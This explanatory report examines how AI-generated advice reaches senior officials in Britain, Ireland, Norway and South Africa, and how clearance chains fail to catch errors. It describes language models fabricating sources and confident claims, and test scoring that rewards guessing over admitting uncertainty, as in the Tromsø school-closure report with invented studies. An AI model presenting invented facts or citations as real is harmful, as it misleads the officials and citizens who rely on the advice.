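# AI-generated advice in government: how it reaches senior officials and who checks it

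## How advice moves up a government hierarchy, and what changes when a machine writes it

Machine-generated advice in government is any text, summary, score or recommendation that a computer system produces, wholly or in part, and that an official uses to help make a decision. Computed scores came first, and agencies have long used them to rank cases by risk, based on the records they hold. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials have also had large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and write answers, summaries and drafts on request. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes British officials using such models to summarise policy papers and group the replies to public consultations.

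The person who makes the final decision is often several steps away from the machine. Officials in between draft, edit, approve and forward the advice, and whether a mistake reaches the decision-maker depends mostly on what those officials check.

### The clearance chain

Suppose a transport minister in London has to decide whether to renew a grant for rural buses. She receives a submission, a short note that recommends a decision and asks her to make one. *Working with Ministers*, a handbook for British civil servants (Jary and Bryant-Smith, 2015), suggests that a submission give the issue, the recommendation, the deadline, the background, and an argument that compares three or four options, including doing nothing. The note first passes along a clearance chain, the sequence of officials who must approve advice before it reaches the person who decides. Departments differ in the details,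 but the steps are roughly as follows.

An official who works on bus policy writes the draft. She looks up the passenger numbers and reads the evaluation of the last grant. She asks the lawyers whether the department has the power to pay, and the finance team whether it has the money. Most of the fact-checking in the chain happens at this stage, because only she has consulted the sources. Even she takes the statisticians' figures and the lawyers' opinion on trust.

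Specialists clear the parts of a paper that cover their own fields. The submissions guidance in *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, requires authors to show which teams, such as finance and legal, have cleared a paper and to name the most senior official who has. For meeting briefs, someone other than the drafter must double-check the data.

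The team leader mostly reads the draft as an argument, checking whether the recommendation follows from the evidence and whether an obvious option is missing. They will ask about a figure that looks odd, but they rarely open the evaluation to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

A senior official above the team leader asks whether the advice fits the government's policy, what it will cost and who will object. Jary and Bryant-Smith think that people *should* become more remote from detail as they rise. They write that senior officials will probably know their department's major programmes but not know offhand how each one works or what it costs.

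The advice then goes to the private office, the small team of civil servants who run the minister's working day. Its staff know the minister much better than they know the subject. They check the advice for timing, clarity and length, and routinely add a covering note that summarises the main points. Jary and Bryant-Smith warn them against redrafting the advice, because a private secretary can change something material without realising it. A special adviser, a political appointee, may also comment from a party-political perspective, which the Institute for Government notes that officials cannot offer.

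The minister finds the paper in her red box, which holds her work for the evening or weekend. A typical box for a senior minister contains 15 submissions, 20 briefings and 25 letters to sign, among much else, and she may well read the paper late at night. She is seldom an expert in the field and was not appointed to be one. She judges whether the grant is worth having and whether she can defend the decision in Parliament, and takes the facts, the law and the sums on trust. DWP wanted the discussion section of a submission to take less than five minutes to read, and warned authors that material left to an annex would probably go unread.

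Each approval on the way up is a sign-off, meaning a named person's approval of advice or a decision, whether or not that person checked its content. Signers vouch for different things. On the *Quality Assurance Sheet* used by MBIE, New Zealand's business ministry, a proofreader signs for spelling and format, a peer reviewer signs that the paper meets the ministry's standards for advice, and the manager signs to being "satisfied with the quality of this document". The Treasury Board of Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province, asks for more. Finance and communications officers initial each submission to indicate that they agree with the information in it. Neither kind of signature shows which sources, if any, the signer opened.

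The number of signatures on a paper can also mislead, because ten people can agree to it without any of them having tested its central claim. In *Submissions of authority*, Greenway (2017) describes the "sign-off gauntlet" of press office, finance, scientists, statisticians and economists from his time in the British civil service. He thinks it serves largely to build consensus across the department, since each reader wants to know whether the paper causes trouble for their own part of the organisation.

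### Routine escalation and escalation by exception

Escalation means passing advice or a case to someone more senior. Most of it is routine and doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything unusual. The bus submission, like every paper of its type, goes up because the decision belongs to a minister.

Escalation by exception starts when somebody judges a matter to be unusual, disputed or high-stakes. In the Australian state of Victoria, under the Victorian Public Sector Commission's *How to brief your minister*, an officer who spots a "matter of significance" takes it to an executive, and a senior executive decides whether the minister needs a brief. A reply from the minister's office that it does not want one should not by itself settle the question. Under the Commission's *Model protocol for VPS engagement with ministerial offices* (2025), staff below executive director need direct authorisation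 from the head of the department before they communicate with a minister's office.

Routine escalation passes errors upward with everything else, and every reader knows that others have already read the paper. Escalation by exception fails when nobody notices the problem, or when the executive who hears about it disagrees. A junior analyst who finds that a cited study does not exist usually cannot tell the minister directly and has to persuade superiors, some of whom may already have signed the paper.

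### Risk scores and generated text

A risk score is a number or category, computed from records, that predicts how likely a case is to have some outcome, such as a benefit claim being fraudulent. Scores usually enter at the bottom of the hierarchy, one case at a time. A caseworker either follows the score or overrides it, deciding differently from the machine's recommendation. Nobody can tell from a single case whether a score was wrong, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. To judge how accurate the scores are, someone has to compare many of them with what happened afterwards. A score can also trigger an escalation, if the rules send every high-scoring case to a supervisor.

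Text generated by a language model goes into documents, so it can pass through the whole clearance chain and reach a minister in the model's original wording. A reader can in principle check each claim separately. The typical danger is fabricated output (often called a hallucination), meaning a false statement or invented source presented as fact.

### Why language models fabricate

A language model first learns, from a very large body of text, which sequences of words are likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace fabrication partly to this stage. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. When a fact like a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to go on except the form an answer should take. The paper shows mathematically that, roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the text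 appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Briefings often rely on similarly rare facts, such as the findings of a single evaluation of a small grant.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so a model that always guesses gets the better score. Kalai and colleagues propose a stated penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. Answering then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be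 right.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which adds to the problem because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will fabricate on some inputs, but also evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication is avoidable, because a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. Such a system would be of little use for drafting a submission, so departments have to plan for some fabricated output whichever side is right.

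The share of references that a model fabricates depends heavily on the model and the request. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, most of them small and cheap, for scholarly references and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% were fabricated. When he asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models gave no formal citations. Newer models are not reliably better. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models without internet access. The share of fake references fell from 22.2% to 14.7% in one pair but doubled to about 20% in another. The newer models also cited far more, so the number of fakes per response rose in every pair. Tools that search the web or work from uploaded documents should do better, so these figures apply more to an official who asks a chatbot for sources without such tools than to a well-equipped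 department.

### What fluent text takes away from a reviewer

Reviewers who cannot check everything look for signs of weak work. Jary and Bryant-Smith say that officials write clearly because they think clearly, and that a vague phrase such as "issues around" hides muddled thinking. A team leader could once treat clumsy sentences, hedged numbers and a half-finished reference as signs that the drafter had not mastered the subject and that the paper needed a closer look.

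A language model writes clean sentences whether or not the content is true. Its errors also tend to be specific. It may write "September 30" where an honest guess would be "in the autumn". Naser notes that invented references are correctly formatted and nearly indistinguishable from real ones. The handbook advises drafters to imagine a sceptical minister asking "Says who?", and a fabricated citation appears to answer that question. The Institute for Government concludes that detecting such errors takes knowledge of the subject, which decreases at each step up the chain.

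Errors also appear in documents that are not obviously bad. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated the rise in non-existent ones since language models came into wide use. Most of the growth was in papers where only a small share of the references failed to match any real work. Spot checks will usually miss errors this sparse. If one reference in twenty is invented, a reviewer who looks up three at random has a 15% chance of finding it.

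The Institute for Government argues that checking a model's work is similar to checking another official's, since people make mistakes too. That seems right for weak arguments but doubtful for sources, because a colleague who cites a report has normally seen it and can say where a number came from. The Institute's paper also notes that senior officials and ministers test advice by asking why the drafter reached a conclusion, and a drafter who relied on a model to weigh the options may not know which political priorities shaped the result. Gathering evidence is also how junior officials learn a subject. The paper still favours using the models, partly because officials could use the hours saved to find out how services work on the ground, which a model cannot look up.

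### The arithmetic of layered review

When a machine writes the draft, the drafting official becomes its first reviewer instead of its author. The draft then passes through four people before it reaches the minister: the drafting official, the team leader, the senior official and the private secretary. Suppose a batch of machine-drafted briefings contains 32 errors. If each of the four catches half of the errors that reach them, independently of the others, two errors reach the minister. In general, *n* independent reviewers who each catch a share *c* let through (1 − *c*)ⁿ of the errors, here (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen.

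If the upper three rely on the first, only one check takes place, and one error in two gets through.

| How the four behave | Errors left after the drafting official | After the team leader | After the senior official | After the private secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All check independently | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| The upper three each check one paper in five | 16 | about 14 | about 13 | about 12 |
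| The upper three rely on the drafting official | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| The drafting official relies on the machine as well | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or failing to look for such evidence. It does the most damage at the lowest level of the hierarchy, because if everyone trusts the level below, a single lapse at the bottom removes the only check on the advice. Experiments have produced mixed results on how often officials make either mistake.

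Even if the upper three reviewers work hard, the share of errors that gets through may not return to one in sixteen. Suppose half of the errors are plain to any reader and the other half can be found only by opening the source. A reviewer who doesn't open the source catches half of the errors, and four such reviewers together still catch only half, because they all catch the same ones. Fluent fabrication makes more of the errors the kind that can be found only by opening the source.

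A catch rate of one half may be too high. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of arXiv, a large archive of unreviewed papers, though those moderators do not aim to audit references. They also followed 2,241 biology papers from first posting to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained in the published versions. Four independent reviews that each let through 85.3% of errors would leave 53% in place. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government documents, although they did not measure any, because anyone can look up a scientific reference in a database but no equivalent index exists for factual claims in policy memos.

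It is still reasonable for each person in the chain to rely on the level below. Reading fifteen submissions at five minutes each takes the minister an hour and a quarter, and she has letters to read as well. A senior official who reopened every source would repeat the work of several teams, and do it less well than the people who know the subject. Hierarchies exist so that senior people don't have to do this. Relying on the level below works when the person at the bottom has actually checked the work and everyone above knows what that check covered.

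To judge how a particular piece of machine-generated advice fared, then, one needs the answers to four questions.

1. **Where did the output enter?** A score on a caseworker's screen and a paragraph in a minister's brief meet different people, and an output that enters late has fewer reviewers left ahead of it.
2. **Who reviewed it?** This means the people who examined the content, who may be far fewer than the people who signed.
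3. **What could they see?** A reviewer may have had the sources and known that a machine was involved, or may have had only finished prose or a bare number. European law asks something close to this when it tests whether a human took a meaningful part in a decision.
4. **What happened to objections?** Somebody may have noticed the problem, and it matters whether they had a route upward, whether the person at the other end could stop the decision, and whether that person did.

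## Advice to ministers in Britain and Ireland: drafting with AI and the limits set on it

Most AI-generated advice that reaches British ministers probably starts when the official drafting it asks a language model to summarise evidence or write a first draft. Government guidance makes that official responsible for checking the result and gives few duties to the people above them. Several Irish departments are stricter and don't let officials use AI to write cabinet papers. A minister in either country can also bypass officials and ask a chatbot directly, as one British technology secretary did.

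### The British tools and where their output enters

Redbox was named after the red box in which ministers receive their papers. The Incubator for AI, a central government team, built it so that officials could use commercial language models on sensitive documents. The Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT at the time. An official could upload a document, choose a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and ask for a summary, a list of themes or a redraft in a different tone. About 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, No 10 and the technology department (DSIT) used it in February 2025, according to DSIT's public record of the tool.

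Suppose the official drafting the rural-bus submission had uploaded the evaluation of the last grant and asked for its main findings. Redbox first converted the file to plain text, which could lose tables and footnotes. The model wrote its answer, which appeared with a reminder in the footer to check it for errors. If she pasted the answer into her draft, the team leader saw an ordinary paragraph. Redbox stored her inputs for 30 days, but not even its administrators could open them, so he could not look up what she had asked.

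DSIT also recorded that some officials used the chat without uploading anything, as if Redbox were a search engine. Redbox couldn't search the internet, so the model had no document to work from. DSIT warned that the answers could be less reliable than those from a web search. Fabricated sources are most likely in this kind of use.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) developed its own version of Redbox, which makes checking easier. The department's *DBT: Redbox* (2025) explains that the system cuts each document into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them and the question to the model. The answer comes with citations, so the drafter can open the document behind a claim. DBT also keeps a copy of every exchange, but the people who can get permission to read the copies are mainly developers, data scientists and evaluators, not the officials who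 clear submissions.

DBT says it uses the tool to gather and analyse information, before anyone weighs the options. It accepts that the output may still shape the decision, because a summary determines which facts later readers see. A minister comparing three options for the bus grant will not notice that the summary left out a fourth.

The Incubator retired the central Redbox in December 2025, but DBT kept its own version and renamed it DBT Assist (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). It now includes a Submissions Checker, which criticises the argument and evidence in a draft submission before the draft goes up for clearance. A policy adviser called the checker "an independent pair of eyes" and said it helps to stop papers coming back for corrections.

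This makes the machine a reviewer as well as a drafter, and its value depends on which errors it finds. A checker that reads only the draft can spot a muddled argument or a claim with no source, but it can't detect that the draft misreports an evaluation it cites. It may also remove the signs of weak work that a team leader looks for. Dennen and Chernbumroong report the adviser's praise but don't give the share of errors the checker catches.

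Other tools help with other parts of a briefing. Parlex helps the officials in charge of a bill plan its passage through Parliament. Consult finds themes in the replies to a public consultation and groups them, and the government first tested it live in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. A minister may see the result as a single sentence about what most respondents wanted. The government gave Redbox, Consult, Parlex and some related tools the collective name Humphrey, after the senior official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Officials who draft legislation also use AI, mostly to check and criticise their drafts, but a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*.

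Microsoft 365 Copilot has spread more widely than any of these. It works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, so an official can ask for a draft in the same window in which she writes the submission. (Copilot was also the source of a football match that never took place in a report by West Midlands Police.)

### Rehearsing with simulated ministers

Some officials have apparently tried to use AI to predict how a minister will react to a proposal. Steerpike, in *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans*, reported in May 2025 that people from the Department for Education, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office had signed up to a service from Nostrada.ai. The company builds a chatbot of each politician from their social media posts, press release quotes and everything they have said in Parliament. Users can try a proposal on the chatbot before it goes to the minister.

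Steerpike, the *Spectator*'s gossip columnist, cites the fact that officials signed up as evidence, but this doesn't show that anyone changed a submission because of a simulated minister's reply.

Officials have always tried to guess how a minister will react, usually by asking the private office. A simulation built from public statements is a poor substitute, because ministers defend policies in public that they question in private. The Institute for Government says that language models in general have little insight into unwritten matters, such as who is really making a decision and what that person thinks. The bus official might drop an option because the simulated minister rejected it, when the real minister would gladly have considered it. Nobody more senior could object, because they wouldn't know the option had existed.

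### Time saved and quality measured

Most of the evidence that these tools help comes from trials of Copilot, and most of it is users' own accounts of their work. The Government Digital Service ran the largest trial, from 30 September to 31 December 2024, with more than 20,000 civil servants, according to the UK government's press release. Ministers told Parliament that data from 12 departments showed an average saving of 26 minutes a day, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd June 2025*. That is about 6% of a working day.

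The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 3,549 staff, mostly in central office roles. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Arzilli, Lynch and Page) estimated that the tool saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The evaluation reported quality as participants perceived it, and 73% thought their output had improved (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*). That figure does not measure how many of the documents they thought had improved contained a false statement, and some may have seemed better only because they read well.

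DBT ran a smaller trial that tested more, giving 1,000 staff Copilot licences for three months from October 2024, according to Thomas and Woolgar (2025) in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*. Users reported saving a little time on most tasks and the most on written work. The evaluators "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity" (quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot*, 2025).

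Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that DBT's evaluators also compared users with non-users on particular tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. In Excel they took longer and were less accurate, although participants' diaries had suggested that Copilot might save time on data analysis. This is the most useful finding in the Copilot trials because evaluators could compare what people believed about their speed with a measurement, and the two differed.

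| Trial | Participants | Time, as users reported it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across government, autumn 2024 | More than 20,000 | 26 minutes saved a day | Users said it improved |
| DWP, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | 19 minutes saved a day on eight tasks | 73% said it improved |
| DBT, three months from October 2024 | 1,000 | Small savings on most tasks | Evaluators found better report summaries, worse slides and less accurate data analysis |

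Some of the saved time went on checking. Nearly a third of the DBT staff said that presentations and code reviews needed more verification when they used Copilot, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Colleagues outside the trial noticed no change in what the users produced. These findings are a weak basis for claiming that ministers got better advice, though the saved time wasn't necessarily wasted. An official who finishes a summary early may spend the extra half hour thinking about it, or may avoid working late.

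In the test closest to a ministerial briefing, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, produced one review of research evidence with AI and one without, for DSIT and the culture department. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) lists the hours each stage took.

| Stage | With AI (hours) | Without AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and synthesis | 34.5 | 55.5 |
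| Selecting studies | 14 | 10 |
| Analysis | 15 | 34 |
| Revising the draft | 27.5 | 18.25 |
| Total | 91 | 117.75 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall. But officials in the two departments judged the human first draft stronger, and the AI-assisted draft needed about nine more hours of revision, which used up about a quarter of the 36 hours saved before revision. The researchers who worked without AI chose their studies faster, because they had read the papers more closely while scanning them.

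With a single review on each side, the exact percentages don't mean much. The more important point for a clearance chain is that the revision happened because somebody read both drafts critically. If the team leader and the senior official had approved the AI-assisted draft without that scrutiny, the project would have recorded a larger time saving and sent up a worse paper, and a department that measures only hours would have rewarded that result.

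The reported savings from Consult are far larger. *Why the policy profession must embrace AI*, an opinion piece in Civil Service World, cites an evaluation on real consultation data in which Consult matched an analysis that would have taken 22 officials 20 weeks, and did it a thousand times faster and 400 times more cheaply. Taken literally, that cuts 20 working weeks to less than an hour. Tech.eu reports that the government has since used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector and says it sped up the analysis.

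A machine is better suited to sorting replies into themes than to writing a recommendation, because an official can check the sorting by taking a few hundred replies at random, sorting them by hand and comparing the results. The sample would also have to include unusual replies, since one letter from an engineer who has spotted a legal problem may matter more to the minister than 10,000 that agree with each other. No senior official will reread 50,000 responses, so whoever checks the sample is in practice the only reviewer of that part of the advice.

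Surveys show that AI use has spread well beyond the trials. In the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, the first to include a question about AI, 27% of respondents said that it saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation Magazine's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. The share was higher in the departments that write a lot of policy advice. *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, gives 57% at DSIT, 54% at DBT and 50% at the Treasury. The question was about time saved, so the answers don't show how many respondents used AI on a submission.

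None of these studies was designed to count the errors that reached a minister. They support using AI to summarise documents and sort consultation replies, provided that somebody checks the result. They give much less support for using it on the figures in a submission, where DBT's measurements were unfavourable.

### What British guidance asks of the drafter and those above

The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, last updated in January 2024 and since replaced, required officials to tell readers when they had used one of these tools, by citing it in a footnote with its web address and any sources they had given it. This applied even if they had edited the output. Officials could use a public chatbot to summarise a published article for the annex of a briefing, but not to write a paper on a change of policy, because their prompts would reveal what the government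 intended.

Such a footnote would have reached everyone in the clearance chain, including the minister. In more recent statements, the government has emphasised checking by the drafter.

In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question in the Lords about guidance on drafting policy advice with AI and measures to ensure accuracy (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She pointed to the AI Knowledge Hub, a government website of principles, prompts and examples that opened in May 2025, and said that more than 221,000 civil servants had taken part in a training programme between October 2025 and February 2026. On accuracy, she said that departments take part in large pilots that produce evidence on how well AI performs. Pilots can show which tasks a tool does badly, but they are not a check on the individual drafts that officials submit.

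Ian Murray, a technology minister, was more specific in June 2026. According to his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), the Hub includes guidance on prompting a model to draft a ministerial submission. The official must read the draft through, make sure it is accurate and relevant, and check that all sources are verified. If every drafter did this, most fabricated references would be caught before the draft was sent on. Murray doesn't mention a separate task for the team leader, the senior official or the private office, or say whether the drafter has to tell any of them that a model wrote the text.

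The AI Knowledge Hub's ten principles require a human to validate every high-risk decision that AI has influenced, and require teams to have clear processes for review and escalation. They also call for openness with the public about where government uses AI systems, but they do not require anyone to tell a minister that a particular submission came partly from a model. A senior official who does not know that AI was involved can hardly give the paper the validation that the principles require.

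It is also unclear how binding the AI Knowledge Hub is. Baroness Lloyd said that it supersedes the AI Playbook, the government's guidance of February 2025. The Hub's *How-tos and resources* page, however, describes its contents as complementing and updating the Playbook, and its *About* page says the Hub is not a comprehensive source of AI policy. An archived copy of the Hub's prompt library from July 2026 lists a prompt for briefing senior people on the benefits of a programme, but none for a ministerial submission. The guidance that Murray described may be elsewhere on the site.

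Ministers want officials to use AI more. In September 2026 the government published draft guidance that told civil servants to use AI only when they needed it and to keep their prompts short, to save energy and money. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had it changed within days because it did not reflect the government's ambition (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). The new version makes officials responsible for any content or decision they produce with AI, and tells them to check the output for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness.

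Making the drafter responsible is sensible, but everyone above her then has to assume that she opened the sources. A team leader who knew that a model had summarised the evaluation could ask to see the source page for the main figure, which takes a few minutes. He could use a provenance record, which states what a machine produced and who checked it, to decide where to look. Even with the old footnote, he would have known that there was something to check.

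In 2025 the government refused to say whether the prime minister received advice prepared with AI, although DSIT's record of Redbox listed No 10 among the places that used it. Given that use, he has very likely received some text written by AI, but the refusal leaves it unclear whether he knew which text that was.

### Irish departments draw the line by type of document

Ireland's rules on drafting with AI vary by department. In April 2026, The Irish Times reported the answers that ministers across the government gave to questions from Ged Nash, a Labour member of the Irish parliament. Several departments forbid staff to use AI to generate a memo for Government, the paper with which a minister asks the cabinet for a decision. Others allow staff to use it for first drafts.

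| Department | Rule on AI and official documents |
|---|---|
| Finance | An aid only; staff should not use it to generate memos for Government, answers to parliamentary questions or ministerial speeches |
| Public Expenditure | Background research only; staff should not use it to generate material for the same kinds of paper |
| Foreign Affairs | Staff may not generate policy documents, speeches or parliamentary answers |
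| Agriculture | Not permitted for any official document |
| Health | Not permitted without an approved business case, and never to create official documents directly |
| Transport | First drafts of some official documents, but not answers to parliamentary questions |
| Enterprise | First drafts, research and support for decisions; staff must be open about significant use |
| Children | Drafting with human oversight; staff must disclose AI-generated content |

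A ban on using AI to draft certain types of document is easy to understand. A cabinet minister who reads a memo from the finance department can assume a person wrote it, and a junior official still has to learn the subject well enough to write one. The bans also cover the papers in which an error would do the most damage.

The rules don't keep machine-generated advice out of those papers, though. The Department of Public Expenditure gives all its staff Copilot Chat and lets them use it for initial background research. An official there can ask it how other countries subsidise rural buses, rewrite the answer in her own words and include it in a memo without breaking the rule. If the model invented a Danish scheme, the cabinet reads about it in the official's words. The people who clear the memo are then worse off than if they had seen the model's text labelled as such, because they have no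 reason to suspect a machine was involved.

The Department of Children's disclosure rule helps those reviewers more, at least when AI generates the text. The Department of Enterprise's rule could go further, since "significant use" might cover research as well as drafting. Both rules depend on officials admitting to AI use, which a colleague may regard as cutting corners. A department that wanted the advantages of both a ban and disclosure could keep the ban on generated memos and ask drafters to say where they had used a model for research.

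### Ministers who ask a chatbot themselves

Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary until September 2025. His department released his ChatGPT logs, which show that he asked for policy advice and, as Tech.eu notes, asked which podcasts he should appear on.

Neither his successor, Liz Kendall, nor Narayan had used ChatGPT or any other chatbot for ministerial business since September 2025, according to the reply to a freedom of information request made in April 2026. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has urged members of parliament to stop writing their speeches with ChatGPT. A government spokesperson said, however, that officials use a range of AI tools to support the work that the two ministers direct, so both may well read AI-generated text in the submissions they receive.

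The Institute for Government sees advantages in a minister using such a tool. A new minister can ask basic questions at midnight without commissioning a briefing or looking ignorant in front of her officials. She learns the subject faster and can challenge advice better. If the bus submission recommends renewing the grant, she might ask a chatbot for the usual arguments against such subsidies and find that the submission omits one of them.

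The Institute also expects officials to find it harder to give a minister good advice, because she can now instantly get superficial talking points on any subject from AI and become attached to them. The private office, which normally decides what she most needs to read, loses some control over what reaches her.

Confidentiality is also a problem. The 2024 guidance barred civil servants from entering anything that reveals the government's intentions into a public chatbot, and a minister's questions reveal more about those intentions than most people's do.

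An answer that a minister gets this way skips the clearance chain, so she is its only reviewer. Something similar happens when a minister's close aides use a model. Head Topics relays a *Mail on Sunday* report that a Downing Street aide used ChatGPT on a train to make a speech by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, more emotive. He gave the speech the next day, which left one evening to check the changes. A wrong figure added that late to a submission could do much more harm than a wrong adjective in a party speech.

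Whether private use of a chatbot helps a minister depends mostly on what she does with the answer. If she tells her officials that ChatGPT described a cheaper scheme in Denmark and asks whether that is right, the drafter can look it up, and the chatbot's answer has only prompted a useful question. If she says only that she has heard the Danes do it more cheaply, her officials may assume she got it from a colleague or another government. A junior official may then spend a day looking for a scheme that doesn't exist, and will find it awkward to report that the minister was wrong.

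## Policy papers with invented sources: Tromsø's school closures and South Africa's draft AI policy

In February 2025, the municipal administration of Tromsø, a city in northern Norway, proposed closing schools and supported the proposal with a report that listed invented studies. In March 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy whose reference list included articles that did not exist. People outside government exposed the invented references in both papers after publication.

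More is known about the Tromsø case because the municipality paid the consultancy PwC to investigate what went wrong, and a local newspaper later obtained the ChatGPT exchanges from the project.

### How the invented studies got into the Tromsø report

In 2021 Tromsø's municipal council decided in principle to have fewer, larger schools, and told the municipal director, who heads the administration, to propose a new structure for schools and kindergartens. On 18 February 2025 the administration opened a public consultation on its proposal, which would have closed eight schools. It published the proposal with an evidence report that included a chapter on research into school size and quality.

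PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) describes a working group of three who did most of the writing: a project leader, an adviser on kindergartens and an adviser on schools. The project leader came from another department and knew how to run projects, while colleagues were meant to supply knowledge of education. But the school adviser left in September 2024, and the municipality brought in a former head teacher as a consultant. A wider project group of union representatives, lawyers, finance staff and others met about every two weeks, but several members thought writing was not their job.

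The project group encouraged using AI to lighten the writing, and people mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts. Somebody asked it to summarise an existing text on school size and then to provide sources. It supplied some, and PwC confirmed that seven of the works cited in the chapter did not exist.

Here the text came first and the sources afterwards, whereas a drafter normally reads a study before describing its findings. A language model asked for references will usually produce something plausible. One invented source was a 2019 analysis of centralisation and resource use by "Jørgensen and Hansen" at the University of Stavanger, a real university. Its subject was what a reader would expect in such a chapter.

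### Who reviewed it

The municipal director, the director of education and one of the two heads of the schools section received the documents on Friday 14 February. The other section head had received a draft two weeks earlier because of a holiday. The administration presented the documents to the heads of its units the following Monday and to the public on Tuesday. The working group had lost two days when somebody brought the deadline forward so that the municipality's executive committee could see the report.

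The managers told PwC that they had too little time to read the documents, and PwC also heard that the shortened deadline had harmed the working group's own checks. PwC questioned whether a review by managers was suited to finding errors, and judged that the one in Tromsø had been too general to do so. Interviewees said that the staff below the managers had the detailed knowledge. Those staff were each responsible for checking their own text, and members of the working group seldom read what others had written.

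Someone did ask, in a comment in the working document, whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. The working group told PwC that it had begun to check the reference list but never finished. The local newspaper, iTromsø, later reported in a headline that someone had warned of errors in the sources two months before publication, which may refer to the same comment.

The person who raised the question was right to be suspicious and recorded the concern in a comment. PwC concluded that the warning got lost because no single person was responsible for quality. In a British department, the team leader would at least have had to approve the paper, but would not have seen the comment if they saw only the final version.

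Under the education department's written procedure, the responsible manager was supposed to stay close to the drafting and review the text before approval. This could have helped, but some members of the working group had never heard of the procedure. It also didn't mention references, although it specifically required the manager to check the wording of the proposed decision.

### Rules without training

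Tromsø had adopted an AI policy on 2 September 2024. It required staff to check AI-generated text before trusting it, to use only tools their manager had approved, and to label text that AI had produced "without human assessment". A drafter who had read through ChatGPT's answer could therefore think no label was necessary.

The municipality announced the policy on its intranet three days later, with a link, and gave no training in it. PwC could not establish whether the policy was already in force when somebody asked ChatGPT for the sources, but thought the text should have carried a label either way.

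The municipality had considered buying the paid version of Copilot for all staff but decided that the organisation was not mature enough. It did pay for individual ChatGPT accounts when a manager approved them, which gave it less control over what staff typed in than a shared system would have. The working group's risk assessment listed 21 risks, including local opposition and lack of time. AI was not on the list, although notes from a project meeting said that members had to use it with care.

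PwC faulted the system rather than individuals, as the municipality had asked it to look at both the school project and the general use of AI. It recommended training, a list of approved tools, and quality assurance that includes a real review of text and references.

### What the chat logs showed

iTromsø, another newspaper and the national broadcaster asked for the logs of what the project had typed into ChatGPT. The municipality refused, and changed its reasons several times. Giske, Skog and colleagues, in *Skolen min*, the newspaper's own account of its investigation, describe how the journalists then discovered that the municipality had already sent the logs to PwC. They appealed to the county governor, who represents the state and hears such complaints. In autumn 2025 the governor ruled that Norway's freedom of information law covers chat logs.

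The ruling matters well beyond Tromsø because a chat log may be the only record of what a drafter asked and what the AI tool produced. But the ruling helps only if someone has kept the log. Britain's central Redbox stored an official's questions for 30 days.

The municipality handed over several hundred pages, which showed much wider use of ChatGPT than PwC had described. PwC had mentioned only the summary and the list of sources. Giske and colleagues write in one place that the municipality generated the whole report with ChatGPT and in another that it generated part, so the extent is uncertain. The project leader had told ChatGPT not to check the quality of the text and sources. There may have been an innocent reason, such as wanting only a language edit, but the instruction looks bad because nobody else checked the document either. The newspaper also reported in a headline that somebody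 had asked ChatGPT which schools the municipality could close.

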